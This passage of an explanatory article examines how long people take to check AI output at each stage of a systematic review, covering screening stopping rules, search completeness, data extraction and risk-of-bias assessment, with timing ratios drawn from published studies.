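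Those savings are much smaller than the ones developers usually report, because the usual figure assumes that the reviewer stops as soon as she reaches 95% recall, and she can't know when that is. In one dataset of 5,999 records, the software had brought up 45 of the 47 relevant ones after fewer than 1,000. The reviewer would then have needed to rule out three missed studies among the remaining 5,029 records. By the formula above, she would have had to check a sample of 63% of them, or about 3,200 records, and find nothing relevant.

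Callaghan and Müller-Hansen deliberately used a simple machine-learning model. Current language models should rank records much better, which would shorten the ranked reading. They would shorten the proof much less, because the share of the remaining records to sample depends on how many relevant studies the review has, not on how good the model is. A better model does make it more likely that the first sample contains no relevant studies.

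As a rule of thumb, many teams stop screening after 50 irrelevant records in a row. In the simulations, this rule saved 41% of the reading on average but missed the recall target in 39% of cases. It also missed studies in the dementia review, where Steijger and colleagues required the reviewer to read at least 10% of the records and then continue until 50 in a row were irrelevant. Screening found 16 of the 30 studies in the final review with the default settings and 21 with the custom settings.

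A run of 50 irrelevant records is weak evidence that no relevant ones remain when relevant records are rare. Suppose the 14 studies missed under the default settings were all among the 3,860 records that the reviewer never saw. A random sample of 50 of those records would have an 83% chance of including none of the 14. Ranking helps if the software ranks the remaining studies highly, but the studies left at the end are mostly ones it ranks low.

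Another common rule is to estimate the number of relevant records at the start and stop once the reviewer has found that many. In *When to stop reviewing*, Kempny, Annac and colleagues (2026) give an example in which 5 of 100 randomly sampled records are relevant, so the reviewer expects 500 among all 10,000. They point out that this estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 160 to 1,130. The reviewer would never reach 500 and would read every record if the true number were 300, but would stop after finding just over half of the relevant records if it were 900.

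A larger starting sample only partly solves the problem. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen worked through an example with 20,000 records, 500 of them relevant, and a starting sample of 1,000. The rule left recall below 95% in 48% of cases and saved no work in 29%. It saved some work with recall of at least 95% in only 23%.

Reviewers often don't report how they decided to stop screening. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) identified 96 reviews in which software had excluded records that nobody read. Reviewers gave no stopping criterion in 57 of the 96 and discussed the bias that automatic exclusion might introduce in only seven. According to *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* (2025), most ready-to-use tools don't include a stopping criterion, and researchers haven't agreed on a suitable one. Callaghan,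 Müller-Hansen and ten co-authors called for robust, well-evaluated criteria in *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (2024).

Teams that can accept an extra assumption can gather evidence with less work. One way is to test the AI on records that people have already screened. In the living review, GPT-4o kept all 60 of the test-set studies that the review finally included. If its true recall had been 95%, it would have kept all 60 less than 5% of the time, so the result is just enough to support a claim of 95% recall. Homiar and colleagues could then apply the same prompts to later updates without sampling the records the AI discards each time. This assumes that new studies resemble the old ones, and the two updates had only three included studies between them, too few to test that assumption.

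Another option is to accept lower recall. *Measuring the impact of screening automation on meta-analyses of diagnostic test accuracy* (2019) suggests tracking the pooled result during screening and stopping once it barely changes. Before stopping, it also recommends finding at least 15 relevant studies and meeting separate criteria for anything else the review needs, such as a complete set of subgroups. This approach suits a review whose only purpose is to produce one number, but is less suitable for a review of rare harms, where a single missed study can matter a great deal.

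### Checking a search

Searching has the same asymmetry as screening, but a search leaves out far more records. A librarian can check someone else's search strategy for missing synonyms, misspelt terms and misplaced brackets. This is quick compared with writing the strategy, although published timings for it are hard to find.

Timings for librarians' work as a whole are easier to find. In *It takes longer than you think*, Bullers, Howard and colleagues (2018) found that librarians spent a median of 18.4 hours on "standard tasks" for systematic reviews. *A decade of systematic reviews*, an assessment of the review service at the medical school Weill Cornell Medicine, cites that median and gives an average of 14.7 hours per review for the service's own librarians. Published reviews took 16.9 hours and unpublished ones took 12.2. These figures cover all of a librarian's work on a review, so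 the search strategy alone took less time.

If a colleague needed an hour to read a search strategy (an invented figure), the ratio of checking time to the 14.7 hours would be about 0.07. The ratio would be somewhat higher, but still low, if we counted only the time spent on the strategy itself. AI-designed searches missed most of the relevant studies in the review by Clark and colleagues, even though the low ratio makes searching look like the easiest stage to check.

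Newer systems do better, but their results are hard to compare. TrialMind's searches found 78% of the studies in 100 published reviews on average, against 19% for what its developers call the human baseline. That baseline used key terms from the research question plus synonyms from a medical dictionary, which is much less than a librarian would do. The teams behind the original reviews had found all of the studies. A single LEADS query found about 25%, and ten queries combined found over 70%. For the single query, Wang and colleagues counted only as many search results as the original review had studies, so the 25% understates what a person would find by reading further down.

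A checker couldn't tell from reading the query whether it finds 25% or 78% of the relevant studies. Sampling the discarded records wouldn't work either, because they are now the rest of the database. PubMed, the main index of medical research, has more than 35 million entries, and a 39% sample would be nearly 14 million records. There is no quick way to prove that a search is complete, so the checker has to look for relevant studies another way and see whether the search found them too.

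The quickest check is to see whether the search retrieves studies that the team already knows. If it retrieves 20 out of 20, the team can be 95% confident that recall is at least 86%. To be equally confident that recall is at least 95%, the team would need the search to retrieve 59 out of 59. These figures hold only if the known studies are a random sample of all the relevant ones. They usually aren't, since people tend to know famous papers with clear titles, which are also the easiest to retrieve.

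A second search that doesn't rely on the first gives better evidence. Suppose the AI's search finds 60 relevant studies and a librarian's search finds 50, with 40 in both. The AI found 40 of the librarian's 50, or 80%, so we can estimate that its 60 studies are 80% of a total of 75. The two searches together found 70, which leaves about five missing. But if both searches use the same obvious words, they will miss the same studies, and the estimate will be too optimistic. Checking the reference lists of the included papers is less prone to this problem because it doesn't depend on search terms.

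All of this takes about as long as searching again. The librarian has to write a second strategy, and somebody has to screen the records it returns that the first search didn't. Screening can easily take longer than writing the strategy, as TrialMind's results suggest. Its searches for the immunotherapy reviews returned 22,084 records and found 80% of the relevant studies, while the baseline returned 958 and found 15%. At 14.6 seconds per record, one person would need about 89 hours to screen the larger set and four hours to screen the smaller one. A broad AI-written search can therefore take a few minutes to produce and an hour to read through, but its results can take two working weeks to screen.

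## How long does it take to check data an AI has extracted?

Checking extracted data is easier than checking a search because most of what the checker needs is in a paper she already has. Data extraction is also the stage with the best data on checking time. In the studies below, checking an AI's extraction took 25% to 84% of the time one person needed to extract the data by hand.

### ExaCT, a tool from before language models

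The most careful timings come from a test of ExaCT, a text-mining tool developed by the National Research Council of Canada and the University of California, San Francisco. For most of the 21 items it extracts, such as the sample size or the dose, ExaCT shows up to five sentences from a trial report that may contain the answer and highlights the words that seem to matter. A reviewer then confirms, changes or rejects them.

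*Creating efficiencies in the extraction of data from randomized trials* describes how three experienced reviewers used ExaCT on 75 trials involving children or young people. Each reviewer extracted data by hand from 25 trials, verified a colleague's extraction from another 25, and reviewed ExaCT's output for the remaining 25. Every trial went through all three processes, each with a different reviewer, so nobody could check the AI's output faster because they had already read the paper. The reviewers timed their work with a stopwatch, to the nearest five seconds.

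Extracting data by hand took a median of 16.4 minutes per trial, and reviewing and amending the output of the extraction tool ExaCT took 13.8. If the tool replaces one person working alone, checking takes 84% as long as manual extraction. If it replaces an extractor and a verifier, who together took 24.7 minutes, checking takes 56% as long.

The lower ratio depends on using one person instead of two. Reviewing ExaCT's output for all 75 trials took 17.9 hours. If a second person had then verified the result in 10.7 hours, the time it took to verify the manual extraction, the total would have been 28.6 hours. Two people needed 32.3 hours without the tool, so the ratio would have been 0.89.

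Verifying a colleague's extraction took 8.0 minutes, which gives a ratio of 0.49 for checking human work. We could only estimate this ratio from the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, and the measured value falls at the top of the likely range of a quarter to a half. Checking ExaCT's output took about 1.7 times as long as checking a colleague's.

Reviewers probably spent the extra time on corrections, since only about half of ExaCT's answers were fully right. The tool often led them to the right part of the paper, which saved time, but they then had to add or change data much as in ordinary extraction. ExaCT's developers had earlier measured a mean review time of 7 minutes 21 seconds on 50 drug trials, where 66% of the answers were fully right. That higher accuracy may partly explain why their time was shorter than the 13.8 minutes, although the reviewers were also different.

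ExaCT's 21 items don't include the trials' results, which usually take longer to extract. The researchers also didn't measure how accurate the data were after a person had reviewed ExaCT's output, so we don't know whether the data produced in 13.8 minutes were as accurate as those from the manual process.

### Timings with language models

The ratio of 0.36 for the custom GPT tested by Sercombe and colleagues is much lower, but their article barely describes the timing method. It doesn't report how many people took part, or whether the person who reviewed the tool's output had already extracted data from the same paper. If so, the reviewer would have known where to look, and the 13 minutes of review would underestimate the time needed by somebody new to the paper.

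The lowest ratio comes from *Evaluating the Performance of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Data Extraction Automation*, by Kasireddy, Chow and colleagues. They developed the model's instructions on seven articles from four cancer reviews, then tested it on 20 others from the same reviews. The model alone took 4.5 minutes per article, the model with human verification took 64.5, and extraction by hand took about 240. Subtracting the model's time leaves 60 minutes of human work, a ratio of 0.25. The round figures of one hour for checking and four for extraction look more like estimates than measured times.

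How much the verifiers checked is also unclear. Kasireddy and colleagues report 117,889 extracted data points. If all of them came from the 20 test articles, each article had nearly 5,900, and an hour of verification would allow 0.6 seconds for each data point. A person extracting them by hand in four hours would have to record one every 2.4 seconds, which isn't possible either. The count may include values that repeat down a table, such as a trial's name on every row of its results. Whatever the explanation, the verifiers can't have compared every data point with the source separately, so the ratio of 0.25 may be too low for a full check.

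*Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* (Ishikane, Kataoka and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller time saving in a randomised crossover trial in Japan. Five infectious disease specialists each worked on four papers about mpox, some with a summary written by OpenAI's o3 model and some without. The software recorded how long each of the 20 tasks took. Tasks took an average of 27.5 minutes with the summary and 34.5 without it, a ratio of 0.80.

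With so few tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for differences between people and papers, Ishikane and colleagues estimated a saving of 7.9 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 17.3 minutes saved to 1.5 minutes lost. Against the baseline of 34.5 minutes, that interval means the work could take anywhere from 0.50 to 1.04 times as long.

The timed task also included downloading the article, assessing it and proposing a clinical action, but o3 helped only with the summary. If the other work took 10 minutes in both conditions, the ratio for the summary alone would be 17.5/24.5, or 0.71. If it took 20 minutes, the ratio would be 0.52. The researchers didn't time the steps separately, so the true figure is unknown.

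Two other features of the trial make it hard to apply to ordinary data extraction. The software gave o3 only the first 10,000 characters of each paper, or about 1,600 words. The papers averaged 3,365 words without references, so o3 received less than half of a typical paper and probably little of its results. The participants were also native Japanese speakers working on English papers, and the summaries included bullet points in Japanese. Some of the saving may have come from reading in their own language, although participants without the summary could use translation software.

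*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study with timings. It was a study within reviews, an experiment on review methods run inside ongoing reviews. Six reviews contributed 63 studies and 9,341 data items. In one arm, a version of Claude (2.1, 3.0 Opus or 3.5 Sonnet) extracted the data and a person verified them, while in the other, people did all the work. The AI-assisted process saved a median of 41 minutes per study.

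The abstract gives the 41-minute saving but not the two times behind it, so we can't calculate a ratio. The ratio would be 0.32 if the human process took an hour, but 0.66 if it took two. With about 148 items per study, the saving is roughly 17 seconds per item. Gartlehner and colleagues say that tracking time consistently was difficult, which is a common problem when people do the work alongside the rest of a real review.

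The error rates given earlier, 9.0% with AI and 11.0% without it, also come from this study. Major errors were about equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%, so the AI-assisted process saved time without being less accurate than the human process it replaced.

| What people checked | Studies | Minutes by hand | Minutes to check | Checking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague's extraction, in the ExaCT study | 75 | 16.4 | 8.0 | 0.49 |
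| ExaCT, replacing one extractor | 75 | 16.4 | 13.8 | 0.84 |
| ExaCT, replacing an extractor and a verifier | 75 | 24.7 | 13.8 | 0.56 |
| Custom GPT (Sercombe and colleagues) | 20 | 36 | 13 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Kasireddy and colleagues) | 20 | about 240 | 60 | 0.25 |
| o3 summaries, including other work (Ishikane and colleagues) | 6 | 34.5 | 27.5 | 0.80 |
| Claude 2.1 to 3.5 Sonnet (Gartlehner and colleagues) | 63 | unknown | 41 fewer than by hand | unknown |

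The two systems from the screening studies fall within the same range, with ratios of 0.37 for TrialMind and 0.73 for LEADS.

### Why the ratios differ so much

Part of the spread comes from how long the data take to extract by hand. The next table shows the times divided by the number of items on each form. Sercombe and colleagues don't state how many items their form had, but it works out at about 39 fields per study, based on 14 fields making up 3.25% of the total in one review and four making up 1.16% in the other.

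| | Items per study | Seconds per item by hand | Seconds per item to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExaCT | 21 | 47 | 39 |
| Custom GPT | about 39 | 56 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 106 | 136 | 34 |

Checking an item took nearly as long with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as with ExaCT, yet the ratios are 0.25 and 0.84. The difference is almost entirely in the manual work, which took 136 seconds per item in the cancer reviews and 47 in the ExaCT study. A registration number takes little time to copy from a paper, so a draft can't save much. One variable in a cancer trial might require several numbers from different tables, which leaves more to save. (It also means that an "item" isn't the same amount of work in each study.)

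The other part of the spread comes from the checking itself, which involves finding the relevant passage, comparing it with the entry, and correcting the entry if it is wrong. The average time per item is then

$$t = l + c + p\,r$$

where $l$ is the time to locate the passage, $c$ is the time to compare it with the entry, $p$ is the share of entries that are wrong, and $r$ is the time to correct a wrong one. A more accurate model lowers $p$. The checker still has to locate and compare every entry, because she doesn't know in advance which ones are wrong.

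The ExaCT study allows a rough estimate of how long each part of checking takes. About 11 of the 21 entries per trial were not fully right, and reviewing all 21 took 5.8 minutes longer than verifying a colleague's work. If the colleague's entries needed hardly any correction, and locating and comparing took the same time in both cases, then each correction took about 32 seconds, and locating and comparing together took about 23 seconds per item. Both assumptions are crude, since human extractions do contain errors and ExaCT's highlighted sentences should have made locating faster.

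On these figures, even if ExaCT made no errors, checking its output would take 23 seconds per item, compared with 47 seconds to extract an item by hand. The ratio of checking time to extraction time would fall from 0.84 to 0.49, the same as for checking a colleague's work.

Sercombe and colleagues' tool had already made most of that improvement. It agreed with the human reviewers on about 90% of fields, leaving around four disagreements per study. Correcting these at 32 seconds each would take about two of the 13 minutes of checking. A perfect model would therefore reduce the checking time to 11 minutes and the ratio from 0.36 to 0.31.

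### What would newer models change?

All the language models in these timing studies are old by current standards. OpenAI released the newest, o3, in April 2025. Today's models probably make fewer mistakes, but if the estimate above is about right, that would save little more correction time. Reducing the share of wrong entries from half to a tenth saves about 13 seconds per item, and reducing it from a tenth to none saves about three.

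Better models would help more if they also made passages faster to find. By the same estimate, locating and comparing took about 17 seconds per field with the custom GPT. Halving that time would save five and a half minutes per study, while removing every error would save two. A model could plausibly halve it by reliably quoting the right sentence, including the column heading or footnote that shows what a number means.

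Elicit, which makes the extraction tool of the same name, claims to have largely solved the problem. It says in its announcement that every extracted value is one click away from the supporting quotation, table or figure, so verification "doesn't offset time savings", but it gives no checking times. Source links saved no time overall in the Data Abstraction Assistant trial, though people made those links by hand.

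The announcement also cites a randomised trial, available as a preprint, designed to show that the tool was no worse than experienced reviewers. Across 5,100 data points, Elicit had a "hallucination rate" of 1.0%, which the company says matched the human rate. The company doesn't say in the announcement who ran the trial, whether it measured time, or how. A low rate of invented values helps a checker, but it doesn't show how often the tool leaves out information or copies a real number into the wrong field.

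Other evaluations of Elicit have been less favourable. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer* (2025) found it 81.4% accurate across 43 studies, compared with 86.7% for human reviewers, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, compared Elicit's answers with human extractions from 20 trials. Only 4.3% of the answers conflicted with the human version, but 45.7% were partial matches that left out important information. They ran the test in August and September 2024, and Elicit has changed since, so these results may not describe the current product.

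Researchers are now testing newer models, although not always for speed. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026) is the protocol for a test of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from February 2026. In one team, a person will extract 70 items from each of 100 trials and a colleague will verify them. In the other, Claude will extract the items and a person will verify them. This is almost exactly the comparison needed for an up-to-date checking ratio, but the planned outcomes cover agreement, accuracy and the stability of the model's answers, and don't include time, which would take little effort to record.

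### Outcome numbers

The time needed to check each item varies widely around the average. The numbers a review pools, such as average scores or counts of events in each arm, are among the slowest to check. The older tools also did worst on these numbers. Sercombe and colleagues' tool agreed with the human reviewer on 77.5% of statistical results, compared with about 90% or more of study and participant characteristics. Problems often arose when a paper reported only p-values but the extraction form called for a measure of effect. In Bianchi and colleagues' test, Elicit's account of the intervention's effects was incomplete for 19 of the 20 trials.

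Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to have narrowed this gap. Kasireddy and colleagues report that 98.7% of the outcome data it extracted were correct and that it found 96.4% of the data it should have found, both close to the figures for other kinds of item. People should therefore spend less time correcting outcome numbers, but comparing even correct numbers with the paper can still be slow.

One reason is that the number on the form may not appear in the paper. Suppose a trial randomised 100 people to one arm, and 81 of them remained at six months. The paper gives their average score as 12.4, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.8 to 14.0, but the review needs the standard deviation. For a sample this large, the usual conversion is

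$$SD = \sqrt{n} \times \frac{\text{upper limit} - \text{lower limit}}{3.92} = \sqrt{81} \times \frac{3.2}{3.92} \approx 7.3$$

If an AI system uses the 100 people randomised instead, it gets 8.2, which is 11% too large. A checker can't find either number by searching the paper. She has to find the interval and the sample size, make sure both refer to the same arm and time point, and repeat the calculation. This is nearly as much work as extracting the number herself, so the checking ratio for this item is close to 1.

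The AI system could make checking faster by showing its inputs and formula. The checker could then see at once that it had used 100, but she would still need to know that the right number was 81.

### Items that need interpretation

Extracting some fields requires judgement about what to include or how to describe it. For example, a trial may list a dozen eligibility criteria in two different places, and a review might need only the ones about age and diagnosis. None of ExaCT's 75 answers for eligibility criteria were fully right, although 66 were partly right. A language model can write a fluent summary of the criteria, but the checker still has to decide whether it contains enough detail for the review.

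Checking an extracted entry against the source is often not enough to tell whether the entry is correct. *OpenExtract* (2026) compares an extraction system with two of its developers' own researchers on 10 papers, with 15 entries each. The developers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Kappa was 0.925 between the two researchers, and ranged from 0.512 to 0.784 between the first researcher and the three language models.

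The developers attribute this to the researchers' discussions about how to interpret the entries, which the instructions to the models couldn't fully capture. They also found that many of their questions had no single correct answer. A checker on such a review needs to know what the team agreed as well as what is in the paper. Someone new to the team would have to learn these conventions first, and per-study timings are unlikely to include the time that takes.

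The results from Gartlehner and colleagues show signs of the same problem. The AI-assisted data were 91.0% accurate and the human data 89.0%, so both must have been right for at least 80% of items, even if their errors never overlapped. Yet the two versions agreed on only 77.2%. If all three figures cover the same items, the adjudicators must have accepted two different answers as correct for at least 2.8% of them, or about 260 items. A checker may spend a minute or two on such a difference and then find nothing to correct.

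### Blank fields and "not reported"

Blank fields probably add the most hidden time to checking, because many systems now omit values more often than they extract wrong ones. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports on a two-year research programme that compared 51,352 AI-extracted data points with completed human reviews. Median accuracy was 100%, and median completeness was 92%. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, found the same pattern in data for meta-analyses. All the models they tested were precise but omitted key information, and instructions tailored to the task raised recall by up to 15%.

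If an AI extracted data with accuracy near 100% and completeness of 92%, a form that should contain 100 values would have about eight missing and almost none wrong. A person who checked only the 92 entries against their sources would spend most of her time on values that were already correct and would not find the eight missing ones.

The gaps also tend to be in papers where they are hard to find. In the two-year programme, the extracted data were less complete for studies with several subgroups, a lot of data or non-significant findings. Leaving out non-significant results is particularly worrying because it can make a treatment look more effective than it is.

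A word search is enough to check some fields the AI left blank. If the registration number is missing, the checker can search the paper for "registered" or for the prefix that the main trial registries use. But the paper may describe a subgroup result or the reason participants left the trial in words she doesn't think to search for, or put it in a figure or supplementary file. To be confident that the paper doesn't report it, she has to read the whole paper.

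A checker may find little from that reading, as ExaCT's results for early stopping show. Only four of the 75 trials reported stopping early, and ExaCT missed two of them. It correctly left the field blank for nearly all the other trials. A checker would have had to look through more than 70 papers to find the two missing answers.

One reading of a paper is enough to check every entry on its form, so the time needed depends mostly on the paper's length. At 240 words a minute, a fairly typical reading speed, an average paper in the Japanese trial (3,365 words) would take 14 minutes to read. Verifying a colleague's extraction took 8 minutes in the ExaCT study, and reviewing the output of Sercombe and colleagues' tool took 13. If the papers in those two studies were about as long, the checkers probably didn't read them in full, and they certainly didn't have time to read them in full and then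 compare every entry separately.

A full reading would lengthen the check from 13 minutes to 27 and raise the ratio from 0.36 to 0.75. The increase would be smaller if the checker compared the entries as she read, since she would no longer have to look for each passage. But she would then be reading the paper from beginning to end with the form beside her, which is how many people extract data by hand.

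## How long does it take to check an AI's risk-of-bias judgements?

The trial in the earlier example randomised 120 people and still had 93 of them at six months. If an AI enters 93, a checker can confirm it from the flow chart. To assess risk of bias, a reviewer has to judge whether losing the other 27 people (22.5%) could have distorted the result. The paper gives the facts for that judgement but doesn't contain the rating. One reviewer might rate the risk as high, while another might notice that both arms lost similar numbers of people for unrelated reasons and rate it as low.

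Checking an AI's risk-of-bias judgements seems to save less time than checking the data it extracts. In a randomised experiment, reviewers who checked a machine's suggestions took 75% to 92% as long as they did by hand, depending on how the average is calculated. In a study with a language model, checking appeared to take about 38% as long as manual assessment, but different people did the two tasks.

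### What reviewers rate, and how often they disagree

Most of the timings come from the first version of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, RoB 1. It covers how a trial generated its random sequence, whether staff could foresee the next patient's treatment, blinding of participants and staff, blinding of the people who measured outcomes, missing outcome data, selective reporting, and any other sources of bias. For each of these domains, the reviewer chooses "low", "high" or "unclear" and adds a quotation or explanation. The newer version, RoB 2, has five domains, and reviewers answer a set of questions to reach each rating.

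Trained people often give the same trial different risk-of-bias ratings. *The methodological quality of 176,620 randomized controlled trials* cites agreement between human raters of 71% to 85%, depending on the domain, with an average of 79%. Suppose a checker agrees with 79% of an AI's ratings, as she would with a colleague's. If her disagreements are independent, she will agree with all four ratings on a four-domain form for only 39% of trials (0.79⁴). In the other 61%, she has at least one rating to reconsider and possibly change.

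This also makes "accuracy" hard to interpret, because it usually means agreement with particular people. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research* lists three tests of ChatGPT models on overall risk of bias, with kappas of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.43. Some of that disagreement would exist between any two review teams. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared OpenAI's o3 with both the original review authors and a new human panel on 50 trials.

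### Three studies of RobotReviewer

RobotReviewer is free software that predates current language models. It was trained on ratings from Cochrane reviews and covers the four domains on randomisation and blinding. For each domain, it suggests "low" or "high/unclear" and highlights supporting sentences in the paper.

Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, recruited 41 volunteers, most of whom had completed at least five systematic reviews. Each volunteer assessed four trials in random order, two with machine learning suggestions and two without. They rated each trial's risk of bias and marked the text that justified their ratings. They took an average of 755 seconds per trial with suggestions and 824 without, a ratio of 0.92.

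After adjusting for differences between people, the researchers estimated a ratio of 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.92). This differs from the unadjusted ratio mainly because it uses logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of very long assessments. Long assessments were more of a problem with suggestions, where the standard deviation was 868 seconds, larger than the average. If the times followed a lognormal distribution, which is common for task times, the typical assessment would have taken about 8.3 minutes with suggestions and 10.4 without, a ratio of 0.80.

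So the software probably made a typical assessment 20% to 25% faster, but a few slow ones offset much of the time saved. Some volunteers may have left the page open, since they worked online with no time limit. A team planning a whole review needs to know the total time, so the 0.92 is more relevant, although the slow assessments make it imprecise.

Even the 0.75 ratio applies only to the four domains that RobotReviewer drafted. If all seven RoB 1 domains took equally long and people rated the other three by hand, the ratio for the full form would be (4 × 0.75 + 3)/7, or 0.86. The true ratio could be higher, because those three include missing data and selective reporting, which Soboczenski and colleagues say need more sophisticated analysis.

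*Accuracy and Efficiency of Machine Learning-Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessments* (2022) reports a later trial of RobotReviewer in real reviews. For each study, one of the two reviewers received a form that the software had filled in, and the other received a blank one. Fifteen teams joined and seven finished, contributing 145 studies. Reviewers were about equally accurate with the software (88.8%) and without it (90.2%). The software saved 1.4 minutes per assessment, but the confidence interval runs from 5.2 minutes saved to 2.4 minutes lost.

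The trial's abstract doesn't give how long the judgements took by hand. If they took 13.7 minutes, as in the online experiment, the ratio of time with the suggestions to time by hand would be 0.90, with an interval from 0.62 to 1.18. The result is compatible with the suggestions either saving a useful amount of time or slowing people down.

Jardim, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Automating risk of bias assessment in systematic reviews*, set out to measure time in two ongoing reviews at the Norwegian Institute of Public Health. They couldn't compare times because neither project leader wanted a fully manual arm, so the study provides no checking ratio. Across 26 trials, reviewers accepted 83% of the RobotReviewer software's ratings and 81% of each other's. The software's ratings were easier to accept because it combined "high" and "unclear" into one category, and a reviewer who chose either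 counted as accepting it.

The six reviewers were willing to use RobotReviewer again but mostly wanted to keep two people on every study, because they valued discussing their disagreements. The number of people affects the total time more than the software's speed does. At the pace of the online experiment, two people working by hand would need 27.4 minutes per trial, plus time to settle differences. One person with RobotReviewer would need 12.6 minutes, at most 0.46 times as long, but 13.7 of the 14.8 minutes saved come from dropping the second person.

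### Timings with language models

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) give a more detailed breakdown in *A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*. They trained Gemma 2, a small Google model from 2024, on 4,321 RoB 1 ratings from published reviews. A person has to select a passage from the paper because the resulting system, TRoB-1, doesn't search it. TRoB-1 then proposes a rating, with a quotation from the passage, for the person to accept or change.

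Two clinicians used TRoB-1 on 24 recent trials, with 161 ratings in total. One spent 330 minutes finding passages and 52.3 minutes checking the output, or about 16 minutes per trial. Two other reviewers, who assessed the same trials by hand to provide the reference ratings, took 947 and 1,088 minutes, an average of 42 minutes per trial. The clinician using TRoB-1 therefore took 38% as long as the manual reviewers did on average.

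Part of the gap may come from slow manual rating rather than from the AI. The manual reviewers could consult protocols and trial registries, and they had reason to be careful because they knew their ratings would become the reference. They took 6.3 minutes per rating, compared with 3.4 in the RobotReviewer experiment. At that faster pace, the 161 ratings would have taken 553 minutes by hand, and the ratio would be 0.69.

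The time ratio of 0.38 doesn't show that people can reach the same quality in 38% of the time. After checking, 82.0% and 84.5% of the two clinicians' ratings matched the reference, while the manual reviewers had agreed with each other on 92.5% of ratings before discussing any. This comparison favours the manual reviewers, because they had far more experience of the task than most clinicians and the reference was their own consensus.

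Lai and colleagues (2025) also compared conventional assessment with assessment assisted by a language model, using trials of complementary medicine. They reported that assisted assessment was much faster and up to 97.9% accurate, though the method relied on instructions written by experts.

| What people checked | Trials | Minutes by hand | Minutes with AI | Checking ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
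| RobotReviewer, average times (Soboczenski and colleagues) | 52 | 13.7 | 12.6 | 0.92 |
| The same, adjusted for differences between people | 52 | – | – | 0.75 |
| RobotReviewer in real reviews | 145 | unknown | 1.4 fewer | unknown |
| TRoB-1, including finding passages (Li and colleagues) | 24 | 42.4 | 15.9 | 0.38 |

For data extraction, the ratios ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. RobotReviewer's 0.92 is above that range and its adjusted 0.75 is in the upper part, while TRoB-1 is near the custom GPT's 0.36. RobotReviewer is much older than the tools with the lowest extraction ratios, which could explain part of the difference, but the 0.84 came from ExaCT, which is even older.

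Most other published speed gains are based on machine run times. *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models* reports that ChatGPT-4o was 97.3% faster than people, comparing its 32.8 seconds per article with 20 minutes from earlier research. Manual times vary too much for a baseline taken from other research to be reliable. *Can AI assess literature like experts?* cites an average of 16.2 minutes per study for RoB 2, but nearly six hours in complex cases.

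Some reviews that use newer models still have people do the whole assessment. In *Impact of nutritional factors on the pharmacokinetics of ADHD medication*, one person rated every study without seeing the ratings from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then revisited the disagreements. The ratio is above 1 compared with one person working alone, because the comparison is added to all the usual work, and probably a little over a half compared with two people. In *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation for Post-COVID-19 Condition*, two authors completed their own ratings before looking at the output of several Claude models. This may improve the ratings, but it can't take less time than ordinary independent duplication.

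### Does the checker have to make the judgement anyway?

RobotReviewer may have saved little time because nobody can check a rating without reading about the trial's methods and deciding what rating she would have given, which is most of the assessment. Or people may have spent the time correcting bad suggestions, in which case a better model would help a lot.

The volunteers' edits make the second explanation unlikely. They changed 27 of the 328 ratings, or about one for every three trials. At a generous five minutes each, these changes would average 1.6 minutes per trial. The volunteers also edited or replaced 126 highlights, about 1.5 per trial. At the 32 seconds per correction estimated for ExaCT, that would add 0.8 minutes. About 10 of the 12.6 minutes are left for reading and judging. A system that made no mistakes would have lowered the ratio from 0.92 to about 0.74.

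The custom GPT for data extraction also had about 90% of its output accepted, but its checking ratio was 0.36. We would expect this if comparing a number with its source is much quicker than deciding whether a rating is fair. The volunteers' acceptance rate may also overstate how good the suggestions were, since a reviewer may accept a plausible rating when she would have chosen a different one on her own.

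TRoB-1's timings seem to contradict this explanation. Once the clinician had found the passages, checking took only 19 seconds per rating, or 5% of the manual time. If finding the text is most of the work, an AI that quotes the right sentence could remove most of that work. Millard, Flach and Higgins (2015), in *Machine learning to assist risk-of-bias assessments in systematic reviews*, had already treated finding the relevant sentences and rating the trial as separate tasks for this reason. According to the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, Lai and colleagues also reported in an earlier 2024 study that reading a language model's written reasons let researchers correct nearly all of its errors.

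But the clinician had to read each passage to select it, and she may well have formed an opinion as she read. If so, the 19 seconds would be the time she took to compare TRoB-1's rating with an opinion she already had. A checker given both the passage and the rating would have to form that opinion during the check. RobotReviewer's users were given both, with the relevant sentences already highlighted, and still took more than 12 minutes per trial.

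They also had good reason to read beyond the highlights. Suppose the quotation says only that staff used sealed envelopes to assign treatments. The checker also needs to know whether the envelopes were opaque and numbered in order, because otherwise staff might have been able to work out or change the next assignment. That detail could be elsewhere in the paper, or it could be missing, in which case the right rating could be "unclear". As with a blank field, the checker has to search the paper to find out. Li and colleagues suggest that this problem may partly explain why the "unclear" ratings remained the least accurate after checking.

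Quotations probably help most when the trial report is clear and the checker is new to the task. In Norway, the less experienced reviewers said RobotReviewer's text showed them where to look, while the experienced ones found much of it distracting. One reviewer said the highlighted sentences weren't always enough, but that checking the article didn't take long for well-conducted trials. Badly reported trials take longer to check, and their ratings are the most open to dispute.

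### Ratings of certainty

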